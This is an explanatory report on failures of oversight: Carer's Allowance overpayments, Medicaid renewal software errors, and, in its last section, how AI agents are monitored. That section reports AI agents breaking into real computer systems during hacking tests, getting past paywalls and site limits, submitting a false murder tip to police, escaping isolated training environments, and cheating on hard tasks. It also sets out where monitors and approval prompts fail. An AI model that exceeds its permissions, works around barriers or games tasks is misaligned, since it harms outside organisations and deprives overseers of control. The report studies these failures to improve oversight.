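Some carers say they did report their earnings. DWP had a backlog of 104,000 reported changes in November 2018, and it used to delete documents after 14 months, sometimes before anyone had acted on them. If it later found an overpayment and had no record of a report, it generally assumed the carer had not made one. Sayce recommended believing these carers unless DWP could prove otherwise, which DWP only partly accepted. The campaigning website Benefits and Work says in *DWP continues to persecute carers even as it begins overpayments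 review* that the reassessment of past debts will not help people whose evidence DWP lost.

### The reassessment

In November 2025 the government published the review and accepted 38 of its 40 recommendations in full or in part. It also admitted that the averaging guidance had been wrong for longer than Sayce had found. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025) gives the period as 10 April 2015 to 2 September 2025.

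The reassessment did not start until April 2026, and DWP kept demanding money in the meantime. In a March letter to the minister, *Carers Allowance* (2026), the Work and Pensions Committee complained that DWP was still pursuing carers based on guidance it knew to be wrong. The committee asked why DWP had not waited, since it might later have to cancel or reduce those demands.

DWP expects to review more than 200,000 cases and to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers, according to UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review* (2026). The government has provided £75 million over three years. In Parallel Parliament's *Carer's Allowance Overpayments Debate* (2026), the minister, Stephen Timms, describes this as money for refunds and hopes to finish in two years. If all of it goes on refunds, it averages £3,000 for each of the 25,000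 carers.

DWP no longer has the records for some older cases, so the carers affected will have to come forward themselves, using an online form that DWP plans to open in late 2026. Centre for Care's *Accountability and action at last for unpaid carers with Carer's Allowance overpayments* (2026) criticises the government for excluding debts that arose from the rules on expenses. DWP does not accept that those rules were unclear.

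There were still no published results in the autumn. In Milne and Timms's *Carer's Allowance* (2026), a parliamentary question and answer from October, the minister said DWP had all the information it needed in the vast majority of cases. He did not say how many cases it had completed or how much it had refunded.

DWP has also received money to investigate every new alert and clear the backlog. It is considering replacing the cliff edge with a taper, which would reduce the allowance gradually as earnings rise, but says this is probably several years away. In July 2026 the government asked carers for their views on changing the earnings limit, as The Droitwich Standard's *Carers urged to have their say as government launches major review* reports.

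### Were the carers to blame?

Neil Couling, the director general of DWP services, gave a different explanation in an internal blog post after the review came out. He wrote that individual failings by carers were "at the heart" of the problem (Butler, 2025, *DWP official blames victims for carer's allowance scandal*). He admitted the averaging error but said it affected "only a relatively small number of cases" (Briefly, *Senior DWP civil servant blames victims for carer's allowance scandal*). In his view, the overpayments ultimately happened because carers did not report earnings over the limit.

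DWP's forecast gives Couling some support. If 25,000 carers benefit from a review of more than 200,000 cases, the averaging error changed the outcome in at most about one case in eight. The rest may include many people who started a job and never reported it, but Sayce could not work out how many because DWP did not keep detailed data on why carers went over the limit. Even so, 25,000 is a lot of people to bill wrongly, and the figure is only a forecast.

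The evidence that carers were mainly at fault is much weaker. To report going over the limit, a carer had to know how DWP would calculate their earnings, and DWP kept its guidance on that secret. One carer who phoned eight or nine times to ask about averaging earnings "kept getting a different answer". DWP's own research in 2020 and 2021 found that claimants were confused by averaging. Carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the overpayments when a fifth of working carers end up with one.

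Couling also leaves out the alerts. A carer's failure to report can explain how an overpayment began, but DWP often had the data to stop it within weeks. It had plenty of warning that it wasn't stopping them. A whistleblower had written to its most senior official, and the National Audit Office (2019) and a committee of MPs had both investigated the overpayments that year.

DWP rejected Sayce's recommendation for a detailed audit of how it runs the benefit, saying earlier scrutiny had given it the insights it needed. The government's internal auditors had written four reports on the problem between 2016 and 2024, but DWP could find only two when Sayce asked for copies.

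## Medicaid renewals: one eligibility error in many US states

One department runs Carer's Allowance, so one faulty piece of guidance could affect claimants across the country. Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. The federal government sets the main rules and pays much of the cost, but each state decides who qualifies, usually with software from a contractor. Even so, about 30 states turned out in 2023 to be making the same mistake, and more than 400,000 eligible people had lost their insurance because of it. A common error is a fault that recurs in many places because they share software, a contractor or a reading of a rule.

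### One family, two outcomes

States normally check once a year whether each person on Medicaid still qualifies. They must first try to renew automatically (an "ex parte" renewal), using data they already have or can get, such as wage records. If the data show that someone still qualifies, the state must renew their cover without asking them for anything. Otherwise it sends a form, and it can end the cover of anyone who doesn't return it, just as an unanswered letter could lead to a false fraud finding in Michigan.

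The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, used invented families to explain the rule to states in *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023). In one example, Martin and Tina live with their nine-year-old child, Susie, and their household income is 90% of the federal poverty level. Their state covers adults up to 133% of that level and children up to 250%, so all three qualify on income, but something else on Martin's record needs checking. The state should renew Tina and Susie immediately and send a form about Martin. The faulty systems treated the household as a unit, so the question about Martin would have blocked all three renewals.

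| | Correct system | Faulty system |
|---|---|---|
| After the automatic check | Tina and Susie are renewed, and the form asks about Martin | Nobody is renewed, and the form asks about all three |
| The form comes back and everything is in order | All three keep their cover | All three keep their cover |
| The form never comes back | Martin loses his cover | All three lose their cover |

Families who returned the form only had to do some unnecessary paperwork because of the fault. If a family didn't return it, their file showed a missing form, which is an ordinary reason to end coverage. A caseworker would have seen nothing odd, and the parents could easily have blamed themselves.

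Children were the most exposed to this error because they qualify at higher incomes than adults. The median state income limit for children was 255% of the poverty level, while most states set the limit for adults at 133% or lower. In a typical state, the children in a family with an income at 200% of the poverty level therefore qualify, but their parents probably don't.

### How many states and people

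On 21 September 2023 CMS announced, in *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023), that 30 states, counting Washington, D.C., had reported the error and that nearly 500,000 people would get their cover back. In *Medicaid Eligibility*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later put the number of states at 29. About 420,000 people lost cover in 28 of them, and the other state fixed the error before anyone there lost cover. CMS told the GAO that states had reinstated everyone by January 2024.

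The number of people affected varied widely by state. Fifteen states each reinstated fewer than 5,000 people, at most 75,000 in total, so the other 13 must have reinstated at least 345,000. New York wrongly dropped about 70,000 people in three months, including 41,000 children, according to *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half-million people after computer errors* (Lieb, 2023). In Massachusetts the figure was about 4,800, none of them children.

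The error was common enough that even a small audit would probably have included a case of it. Lieb reports that by late September, states had dropped more than seven million people for all reasons since renewals resumed that spring, and 420,000 is about 6% of seven million. At that rate, a random sample of 50 of those cases would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one caused by the error. But an auditor who understood the rule as the state did would have approved all 50.

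### How the error came to light

The US Digital Service (USDS), a federal team of engineers and designers, was the first to see the fault, according to its guide *Individual/household determinations*. It was helping states renew more people automatically. Luke Farrell, who led some of that work, writes in *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements* that his group of six wanted to know why Oregon renewed 86% of people automatically in July 2023 and Pennsylvania less than 5%. The group was not looking for breaches of the rules. No state could have found this clue in its own records, because it came from comparing the rates of states that had similar policies on paper.

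The group went through the rules as each state had programmed them and used data to trace where people dropped out. It held long meetings between policy directors and the staff who maintained the software. The mistakes it had to correct included multiplying quarterly income by 12 to get annual income and denying children because their parents were ineligible. According to Farrell, years of miscommunication and contractors' mistakes had built up in many states' systems, and the states had never had the capacity to recheck them.

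CMS wrote to every state on 30 August, ordering them to test their renewal software and report back within two weeks. States could declare that they already complied. In *State Response Due Today on Ex Parte Noncompliance Issue Impacting Kid's Coverage* (2023), Georgetown University's Center for Children and Families (CCF) asked how anyone would know whether a state had checked thoroughly. Yet 30 states reported that they were not complying, probably because the letter explained the rule with examples that were hard to misread.

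Georgetown CCF's *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023) records that Texas and Florida both declared that they complied. GAO reports that CMS later found that about 100,000 eligible people in Texas had lost coverage because of other system errors. In some cases, the system had dropped people without processing the forms they had returned. Because these were different faults, they don't prove that Texas's declaration was false, but they do show that it gave little assurance that the system was working correctly.

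### Three years without consequences

Nobody has established when the household error began. The rules on automatic renewal came with health reforms that took effect in 2014, so the error could have been nearly ten years old in some states. GAO describes the requirement as long-standing and says CMS had not detected the breaches. But it also reports that system changes a few states made hurriedly in early 2020 later disrupted automatic renewals, so some of the faults may have been newer.

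From March 2020 to March 2023, Congress gave states extra money on condition that they kept people enrolled in Medicaid. Officials in 22 states kept checking eligibility during those years but didn't end anyone's coverage. If their software wrongly found a whole household ineligible, the family stayed insured and had no reason to complain.

When renewals resumed, enrolment had grown by nearly a third. Officials in one state told the auditors that their monthly caseload was double what it had been before the pandemic, and many families had stopped paying attention to renewal letters. These effects multiply. Suppose a state renews 10,000 households a month, and 20% of them include both someone the state can renew using its data and someone it can't. If 15% of those mixed households don't return the form, the faulty software wrongly drops people in 10,000 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 300 households. If the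 caseload and the share of missing forms both double, it wrongly drops people in 20,000 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 1,200 households, four times as many.

Any state that already had the fault before 2020 would have been dropping eligible children every month, so the pandemic pause can't explain why nobody noticed then. Fewer children were presumably dropped, and a parent could reapply. CMS also had less data, because Congress did not require states to report monthly renewal figures until 2023. The declaration CMS asked for covered only people dropped since 1 April 2023, so the official count leaves out anyone wrongly dropped earlier.

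### Contractors or a misread rule?

A single fault in systems run by the consulting firm Deloitte doesn't explain the error very well, although many states share the contractor. At least 25 states have hired Deloitte to build or run the systems that control access to benefits, according to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled*. The list of affected states in Mostly Medicaid's *CMS requires 30 states to pause Medicaid disenrollments after systems error* includes Deloitte's clients Kentucky and Pennsylvania but not its clients Tennessee, Texas, Florida and Michigan.

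That comparison has weaknesses because the list depends on what states reported about themselves. Texas was barely doing automatic renewals, according to Georgetown CCF. Michigan hosted the first USDS pilot, which *Cutting red tape for Americans renewing health coverage and government workers* describes, and might have fixed the problem before CMS asked. The error that cut off new mothers in Florida, reported by KFF Health News, is a better candidate for an error that came from a contractor, because GAO describes a similar one in Texas. But the similarity doesn't prove that the two states shared any code.

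Deloitte says the states own the systems and that it builds each one to the state's specifications. If so, the firm is less responsible for the error, and the error is less likely to have spread between states through shared code. State officials and the firm turn policy into code together and in private, so outsiders often can't tell who made a mistake, as KFF Health News found.

Testimony from a Deloitte witness in a Florida case suggests that the firm's teams in one state might not hear about a fault found in another. Asked about the notices that states send to people on Medicaid, the witness had no specifics on what the firm's other projects did, although Deloitte advertised "technical expertise drawn from across the nation" when it bid for work in Michigan. This is only one witness, and Upturn chose the passage to support its complaint, in *Supplemental Evidence to our Federal Trade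 Commission Deloitte Complaint*.

A shared misreading of the rule explains the pattern better. Illinois officials told GAO that they had not understood federal guidance to require a separate review for each person, so the state programmed its systems to review households. Cindy Beane, who ran Medicaid in West Virginia and was president of the national association of Medicaid directors, told Lieb that it "was never clear that this was against the rule". Officials had a reason to claim confusion, because states that broke the rule risked losing federal money. The regulation also refers to "the individual". Still, the confusion is believable, because states may process a family's renewals together as long as they decide each person's case separately, and a programmer working from a single family file could easily miss that condition.

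CMS could also have caught the mistake. The federal government pays 90% of the cost of developing these systems and 75% of the cost of running them, according to KFF Health News. In 2024, CMS told the auditors that it was working to better align its reviews of state systems with the eligibility rules. That suggests a system could previously pass a review without anyone checking how it handled a family like Martin's.

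### Tennessee: leaving the errors for victims to find

Tennessee was not on the list, but its system also had serious faults. Deloitte built the system, and TennCare, the state's Medicaid programme, launched it statewide in May 2019. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found that programming errors and design defects had stopped the system from consistently checking every category under which a person might qualify. For several months it did not reliably load the markers identifying certain disabled people. Staff could look up the markers by hand but did not always do so.

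While moving records to the new system, TennCare merged DiJuana Davis's family with another family that had the same case number in the old system. It then sent her letters to the wrong address, got no reply, and ended coverage for her and her five children. Davis found out when she phoned three days later, and she could not have an operation TennCare had already approved.

TennCare couldn't tell which other families it had mixed up, so it relied on people to appeal or apply again. But it refused a hearing to anyone who did not raise what it considered a valid factual dispute. It also had a policy of rejecting claims that a notice never arrived, although errors like Davis's caused letters to go missing. Its notices told people that it had considered them for different kinds of cover, which the judge found misleading.

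The plaintiffs did not prove all their claims, but Crenshaw held that TennCare had broken Medicaid law, disability law and the Constitution. He wrote that the state "sat on its hands for months" before fixing system-wide errors, as quoted in Tennessee Lookout's *Federal court*.

GAO reports that a defect in California kept about 175,000 people on Medicaid after the state should have removed them. Appeals were unlikely to expose this kind of error.

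### Work requirements and the tests for them

A 2025 federal tax and spending law makes Medicaid depend on work for some adults. Its main Medicaid provisions were due to start from late 2026, and states spent the year rushing to reprogram their systems. Kentucky started within days of the law's signing and approved $1.6 million of initial changes on an "emergency" basis, some of them for food aid, according to KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* (2026). Within two months of an earlier quick launch, in 2016, the state had identified about 600 defects, ArcaMax reports. A later fault that blocked online applications took ten months to fix, according to KFF Health News.

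Many of the new restrictions exempt disabled people, so the software first has to identify them. In September 2025 Michigan refused Medicaid to Marie Noon, who has a rare form of arthritis. Her lawyer thinks the system failed to register her disability, which the state already had on record, and so counted too much of her pay. Noon won in January 2026 after months of appeals. Michigan told KFF Health News that it knew of no widespread problem, and Deloitte said it had found no fault that routinely led to disabled people being refused. The lawyer's organisation hears of perhaps two or three such refusals a month. The error may be rare, or few of the people affected may find a lawyer.

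It is unclear how much testing the new rules must pass before states use them. The main federal deadline in 2026 concerns the old rules. In *State Compliance with Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements by December 31, 2026*, Tsai (2024) told every state to assess its renewal process by the end of 2024 and send CMS evidence. States with faults must report every six months and comply fully by 31 December 2026. CMS cited detailed policy and systems documents as an example of sufficient evidence. These might have exposed a misreading like Illinois's, but they can't show that the software does what they describe.

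Farrell adds that the team that reviewed the states' code no longer exists in that form, and that CMS has much less capacity to help. He has an interest in showing that the team was valuable. In a four-state study he co-wrote, the share of people who lost coverage over paperwork fell by 8.3 percentage points after the team's visits, relative to other states.

USDS had recommended a more direct test. Before each month's renewals, a state copies its real data into a separate environment, runs the software there, and searches the results for people who would wrongly lose coverage. Staff then renew those people before the real run. As with Wells Fargo's mortgage software, someone first has to work out the correct results without relying on the software.

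A test with an invented family could also check how the software applies the new rules. One adult is exempt because of a disability, the other has a job that doesn't appear in the wage records, and their child doesn't have to work. If all three otherwise qualify, the software should renew the disabled adult and the child, and ask only the other adult for proof.

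## AI agents: what monitoring caught and missed in 2025 and 2026

An invented family is a good test of Medicaid software because the software applies the same rules to every household. An AI agent chooses its own steps and may choose different ones next time, so passing a test is weaker evidence of how it will handle the next case. Its overseers also have to monitor its real work. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, both disclosed that their agents had used the internet in ways the companies had not intended.

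### Five ways to oversee an agent

Suppose a building firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. A timber merchant sends an invoice for £1,840, and the agent pays it. Before the money arrives, the merchant sends a reminder with the same invoice attached. The agent treats the invoice as a new bill and pays again.

Many agents ask for permission before making a payment. But the prompt for the duplicate payment, "Pay £1,840 to the timber merchant?", is the same one the manager correctly approved last week. The agent's activity log lists both payments, but someone has to read it to notice. An automatic monitor, often another AI model that reads the log, may miss the error if it checks only for broken rules, because this agent is allowed to pay invoices. An accountant who compares payments with deliveries at the end of the month should find the error, but weeks after the money has gone. The merchant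 could also report it, but has a financial reason to delay.

| Method | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt, before an action | A wrong amount, recipient or action that the prompt displays | A bad reason for a normal-looking action; anything the agent does without asking |
| Activity log | Skipped steps and unsuitable sources | Anything nobody reads; effects outside the agent's own tools |
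| Automatic monitor | Known kinds of misbehaviour, in more logs than people could read | Kinds its designers did not describe; agents nobody has connected to it |
| Later review by people | Errors of judgement and method | Cases the reviewers don't pick |
| Outside report | Harm that somebody notices and can trace to the agent | Harm that looks like ordinary human activity |

When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it promised that the agent "requests permission before taking actions of consequence". Passi and Singh quote this promise in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study for the research institute Data & Society, and doubt that asking permission gives users much control. They think companies favour permission prompts partly because a prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

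We can't tell whether prompts work from the share that people approve. Someone who approves 95 out of 100 may be clicking without reading, or may have an agent that was right 95 times. Planted errors are a better test, because the researchers know which actions the person should have stopped. In the programming experiment described earlier, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed only 39% of the defects that had passed the automatic checks. A manager who sees one line about a payment has less information than the people in that experiment had, although a payment is easier to understand than a program.

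### A right answer from the wrong method

Passi and Singh did part of their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One task used video of fruit flies near a small light. The agent had to calculate how fast the flies moved with the light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used one fly's data for all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the range the laboratory accepted. The team found the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer.

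In another task, the agent had to label each video frame by whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging forward. Some programming languages number the first frame 0 and others number it 1. If an agent moves data from one kind to the other without adjusting the numbers, every label shifts by one frame. The program still runs without an error, and the graph looks plausible.

Most of the labels would also still be right. If each phase of a step lasts 20 frames, a shift of one frame gives one frame in 20 the wrong label. Someone who checks ten random frames has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of seeing a wrong label, and could easily blame it on a blurred picture. The lead researcher had a quick check for bigger mistakes, but a one-frame shift passes it. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the check is whether their lines on a graph rise and fall in turn.

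Reading the whole log would in principle expose errors like these, but it can take a long time. In an example given by Passi and Singh, researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading it to check that one answer would take half an hour. Asking the agent to explain itself would be quicker, but such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

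More detailed instructions can prevent some errors, but the biologists argued about whether to spell out every step of a task, because a scientist who does so has already done much of the thinking. In one small trial, the agent performed slightly better with detailed instructions but cost more to run.

The laboratory's staff tested agents as their job and knew the right method. An office worker using an agent to summarise sales figures probably has less time to check a plausible answer and less reason to suspect it. The fieldwork gives no error rates, so it can't show how common these failures are in either setting.

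### Anthropic's search of its own records

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems in three incidents during tests of the models' hacking skills. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. One incident affected 15 systems, including a security company's. In another, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise. According to Fortune (2026), none of the affected organisations had noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

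Anthropic found the incidents in its own records, but its first search missed one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company searched about 141,000 transcripts, the full records of what a model did, from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search left out another set of transcripts from tests that had also been online. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained a fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

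Anthropic could not have found that incident however carefully it read the first 141,000 transcripts, because the incident was not in them. In the same way, an auditor who checks only water customers with a settled tariff cannot find billing errors in other customers' accounts.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per transcript, a person would have needed about 153,000 hours, or 85 years of full-time work, so the review depended on an automatic monitor.

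The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but with only four incidents, a search that catches half of such cases would still find all of them about 6% of the time (0.5^4). Anthropic also knew beforehand what these four looked like, which may have helped it design a search that would find them. And because a Claude model was reviewing the work of other Claude models, they may share a blind spot. The reviewer could then excuse an action for the same reason the agent took it, which would be a shared error of the kind that affected the Medicaid systems.

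The search also relied on the transcripts being accurate. They apparently were in these incidents, since Anthropic found that Claude never tried to hide evidence of what it had done.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another set of incidents, from its hacking tests of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond what the test allowed in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, and affected real people and organisations. In this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, which was their normal practice at the time but no longer is.

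By the end of August Anthropic had also built a monitor that works while an agent is running. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a big improvement on finding a break-in months later. But the monitor can only block actions it recognises as one of these two kinds, and some of the actions Anthropic disclosed next might not have fitted either.

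### What the agents did on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less serious actions. It sorts them into four groups:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- reaching data that the agent lacked the payment or permission to see
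- getting round limits on the agent's own tool for reading web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as instructed, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, notes that this happened in the company's everyday internal use as well as in tests.

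It is hard to tell from the result whether an agent persisted past a barrier. The user sees a failure report when an agent stops at a paywall. If the agent gets past the paywall and delivers the data, a user who checks only the data will think it has done well, and the website's owner may see only another visitor.

Anthropic found these actions in a review of its models' activity that began in July, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). So the company learned about them by looking back through its records, not from an alarm at the time. It judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons,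 but without the names outsiders cannot check the judgement about impact.

Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and began changing how it trains its models. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it was confident it could control its agents. According to Сизов, Anthropic acknowledged that its training did not yet keep models within bounds well enough when they search the web or operate a computer, two of the main things customers want agents to do.

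### The false tip in Philadelphia

In one case, an agent sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website that collects information for the Philadelphia police. The dates come from Anthropic's report, CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, and an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026).

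| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 is inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. It fills in the tip form and indicates that it may have information about a murder. The website marks the tip as spam, and it never reaches the police. |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police, who then find the tip in the website's records. |
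| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report. |

The police heard about the tip 81 days after the agent sent it, a period that includes the time Anthropic took to find the tip and to report it. They called the delay "unacceptable". They said that unsolved cases involve grieving families, and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, also emphasises the delay.

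A spam filter blocked the tip before it could harm the investigation. This also removed the best chance that somebody outside Anthropic would notice, because nobody investigates where spam comes from. Even if the tip had got through, a detective might have spent a day on it and concluded that a member of the public was mistaken or lying, because only Anthropic had a record showing that an AI model had written it.

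The monitor that Anthropic built in August might not have stopped the tip. This agent did not have to escape a test environment to reach a public web page, and its task required it to use real websites. An approval prompt would probably have worked, since few people would agree to send an invented murder tip. But a process that works through random web pages is useful because nobody has to approve each step. A rule against submitting forms would also have worked, although it would have prevented the agent from practising tasks that involve forms.

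### METR's doubts about the monitoring

Outside reviewers can look for errors that a company has missed or would rather not mention, if the company lets them see enough. In March METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's risk report on one model, Claude Opus 4.6. In August Anthropic published another risk report, which rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims that it did not intend) as low, up from very low.

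METR assessed the August rating in a separate review, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

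Doubt about detection weakens the evidence for a low risk rating, even if the rating is right. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic's methods would produce a low rating 95% of the time if the risk was low and 80% of the time if it was higher. Someone who thought the two equally likely before seeing a low rating should afterwards put the chance that the risk is low at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. Any method that usually gives the same answer in both situations provides only weak evidence for that answer.

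At least one gap in the monitoring was very basic. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, shows that Anthropic's August report includes an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Even an accurate monitor can't catch anything in the work of an agent it isn't connected to.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR ran a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to a summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR analysed 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour, monitors caught more than 80% of the misbehaviour in artificial scenarios, and 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. A company that checked only whether its agents had finished the job would have counted those cases as good work.

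If an agent misbehaves 50 times and a monitor catches 40, or 80%, the ten it misses will probably resemble each other, because a monitor that overlooks one kind of action will tend to overlook it again. Artificial scenarios also test only for misbehaviour that their writers have thought of, and nobody at Anthropic is likely to have written one about a murder tip.

### OpenAI's pause and new controls

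OpenAI put more emphasis on preventing agents from reaching the internet in the first place. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains the controls it has introduced. The document divides a model's life into three stages:

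1. During research, OpenAI contains the model in an isolated environment.
2. When its own staff begin using the model, it tests for misalignment and monitors the model closely.
3. After release, it tries to prevent misuse and misalignment among a much larger number of users.

OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a 9 November announcement of Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

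The 35 seconds are counted from when a person or program gives the order to stop. Anthropic's agent sent its tip 81 days before the police heard about it. The two companies' systems differ, but a quick stop doesn't help if nobody has recognised the action as a problem. It helps more when an agent keeps going, as the one that scanned 9,000 targets did.

OpenAI also used its own models to attack the new barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes how the models found ways to escape isolated computers, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming frontier training. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, links the new measures to a series of incidents. In September, the company had disclosed six reports of "unexpected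 or concerning" behaviour by its models.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The proposal would put the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. Its effect will depend on who judges the documents, since the developer writes them and also wants the training to continue.

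Cutting off an agent's internet access works during training, but an agent needs to be online to book a customer's rail tickets. OpenAI points out that its research environments differ from the settings in which customers use its released models. After release, the company has to rely more on monitors, users and the model's training. An agent tested only on simulated websites can't send a false tip to a real police force, but some problems may be harder to find because the agent may behave differently on real websites.

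### When the agents belong to different companies

Another limit for a business that uses agents is that its logs and monitors cover only its own systems. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, examine this problem in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They divide the use of multiple agents into three tiers, according to who can make rules for the agents.

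| Tier | Example | Who can fix a problem |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | An insurer's internal system for processing claims | The insurer |
| Several organisations agree on rules | A marketplace where buyers and sellers use their own agents | Each company for its own agents, and all of them together for the rules |
| Nobody governs the whole | Agents that meet on the open internet | Often no single body |

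Failures in the second and third tiers can come from interactions between agents, even if each agent works as its owner intended. Suppose a travel company's agent asks a hotel's agent for a flexible booking. The hotel uses "flexible" to mean that guests can change their dates, but the travel company uses it to mean that they can cancel for a refund. The hotel's log shows that its agent sold the right product, and the travel company's log shows that its agent bought what the customer requested. If 5% of guests try to cancel, the other 95% never discover the mistake. To find it before a guest tries to cancel, someone would have to compare the two companies' terms, which neither company's monitor would do. Similarly, a bank judging a disputed purchase by a shopping agent may lack the other company's log.

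Reid and colleagues warn that agents can also produce problems faster than their overseers can intervene. Their report analyzes risks and controls but does not measure how often these failures happen. Its most practical advice is for a business to work out which tier a system belongs to before deploying it, because switching off its own agent may not fix a problem that involves someone else's.

Passi and Singh recommend that businesses insist on access to an agent's logs and the right to an independent investigation before they adopt it. They also want each business to decide in advance who can stop an agent or withdraw its passwords, and to give those people enough time and training. Otherwise an employee who supervises the agent may take the blame for failures they had no real chance of preventing. They call such an employee a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the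 force of a crash. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term in a 2019 paper. Subpostmasters who had to answer for Horizon's figures without seeing its records were in a similar position.

### What EU law requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act includes duties on human oversight and incident reporting, but most of those that would affect businesses using agents have not taken effect. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

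| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them to the authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk duties, including human oversight, for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

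Under the Act's high-risk rules, developers will have to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Developers will also have to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the system will have to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements resemble what Passi and Singh recommend, but most of them don't take effect until the end of 2027.

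The incident-reporting duty already applies to companies such as OpenAI. Developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice as one way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI has published a governance framework that explains how its practices fit that code and a California law on frontier AI.

However, the duty covers serious incidents, which the Act defines by their harm, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A false tip in a spam folder, even a European police force's, is very unlikely to qualify. Yet the tip revealed a fault that could have done real damage on another website. A rule based on harm will tend to leave out errors that somebody caught by luck.

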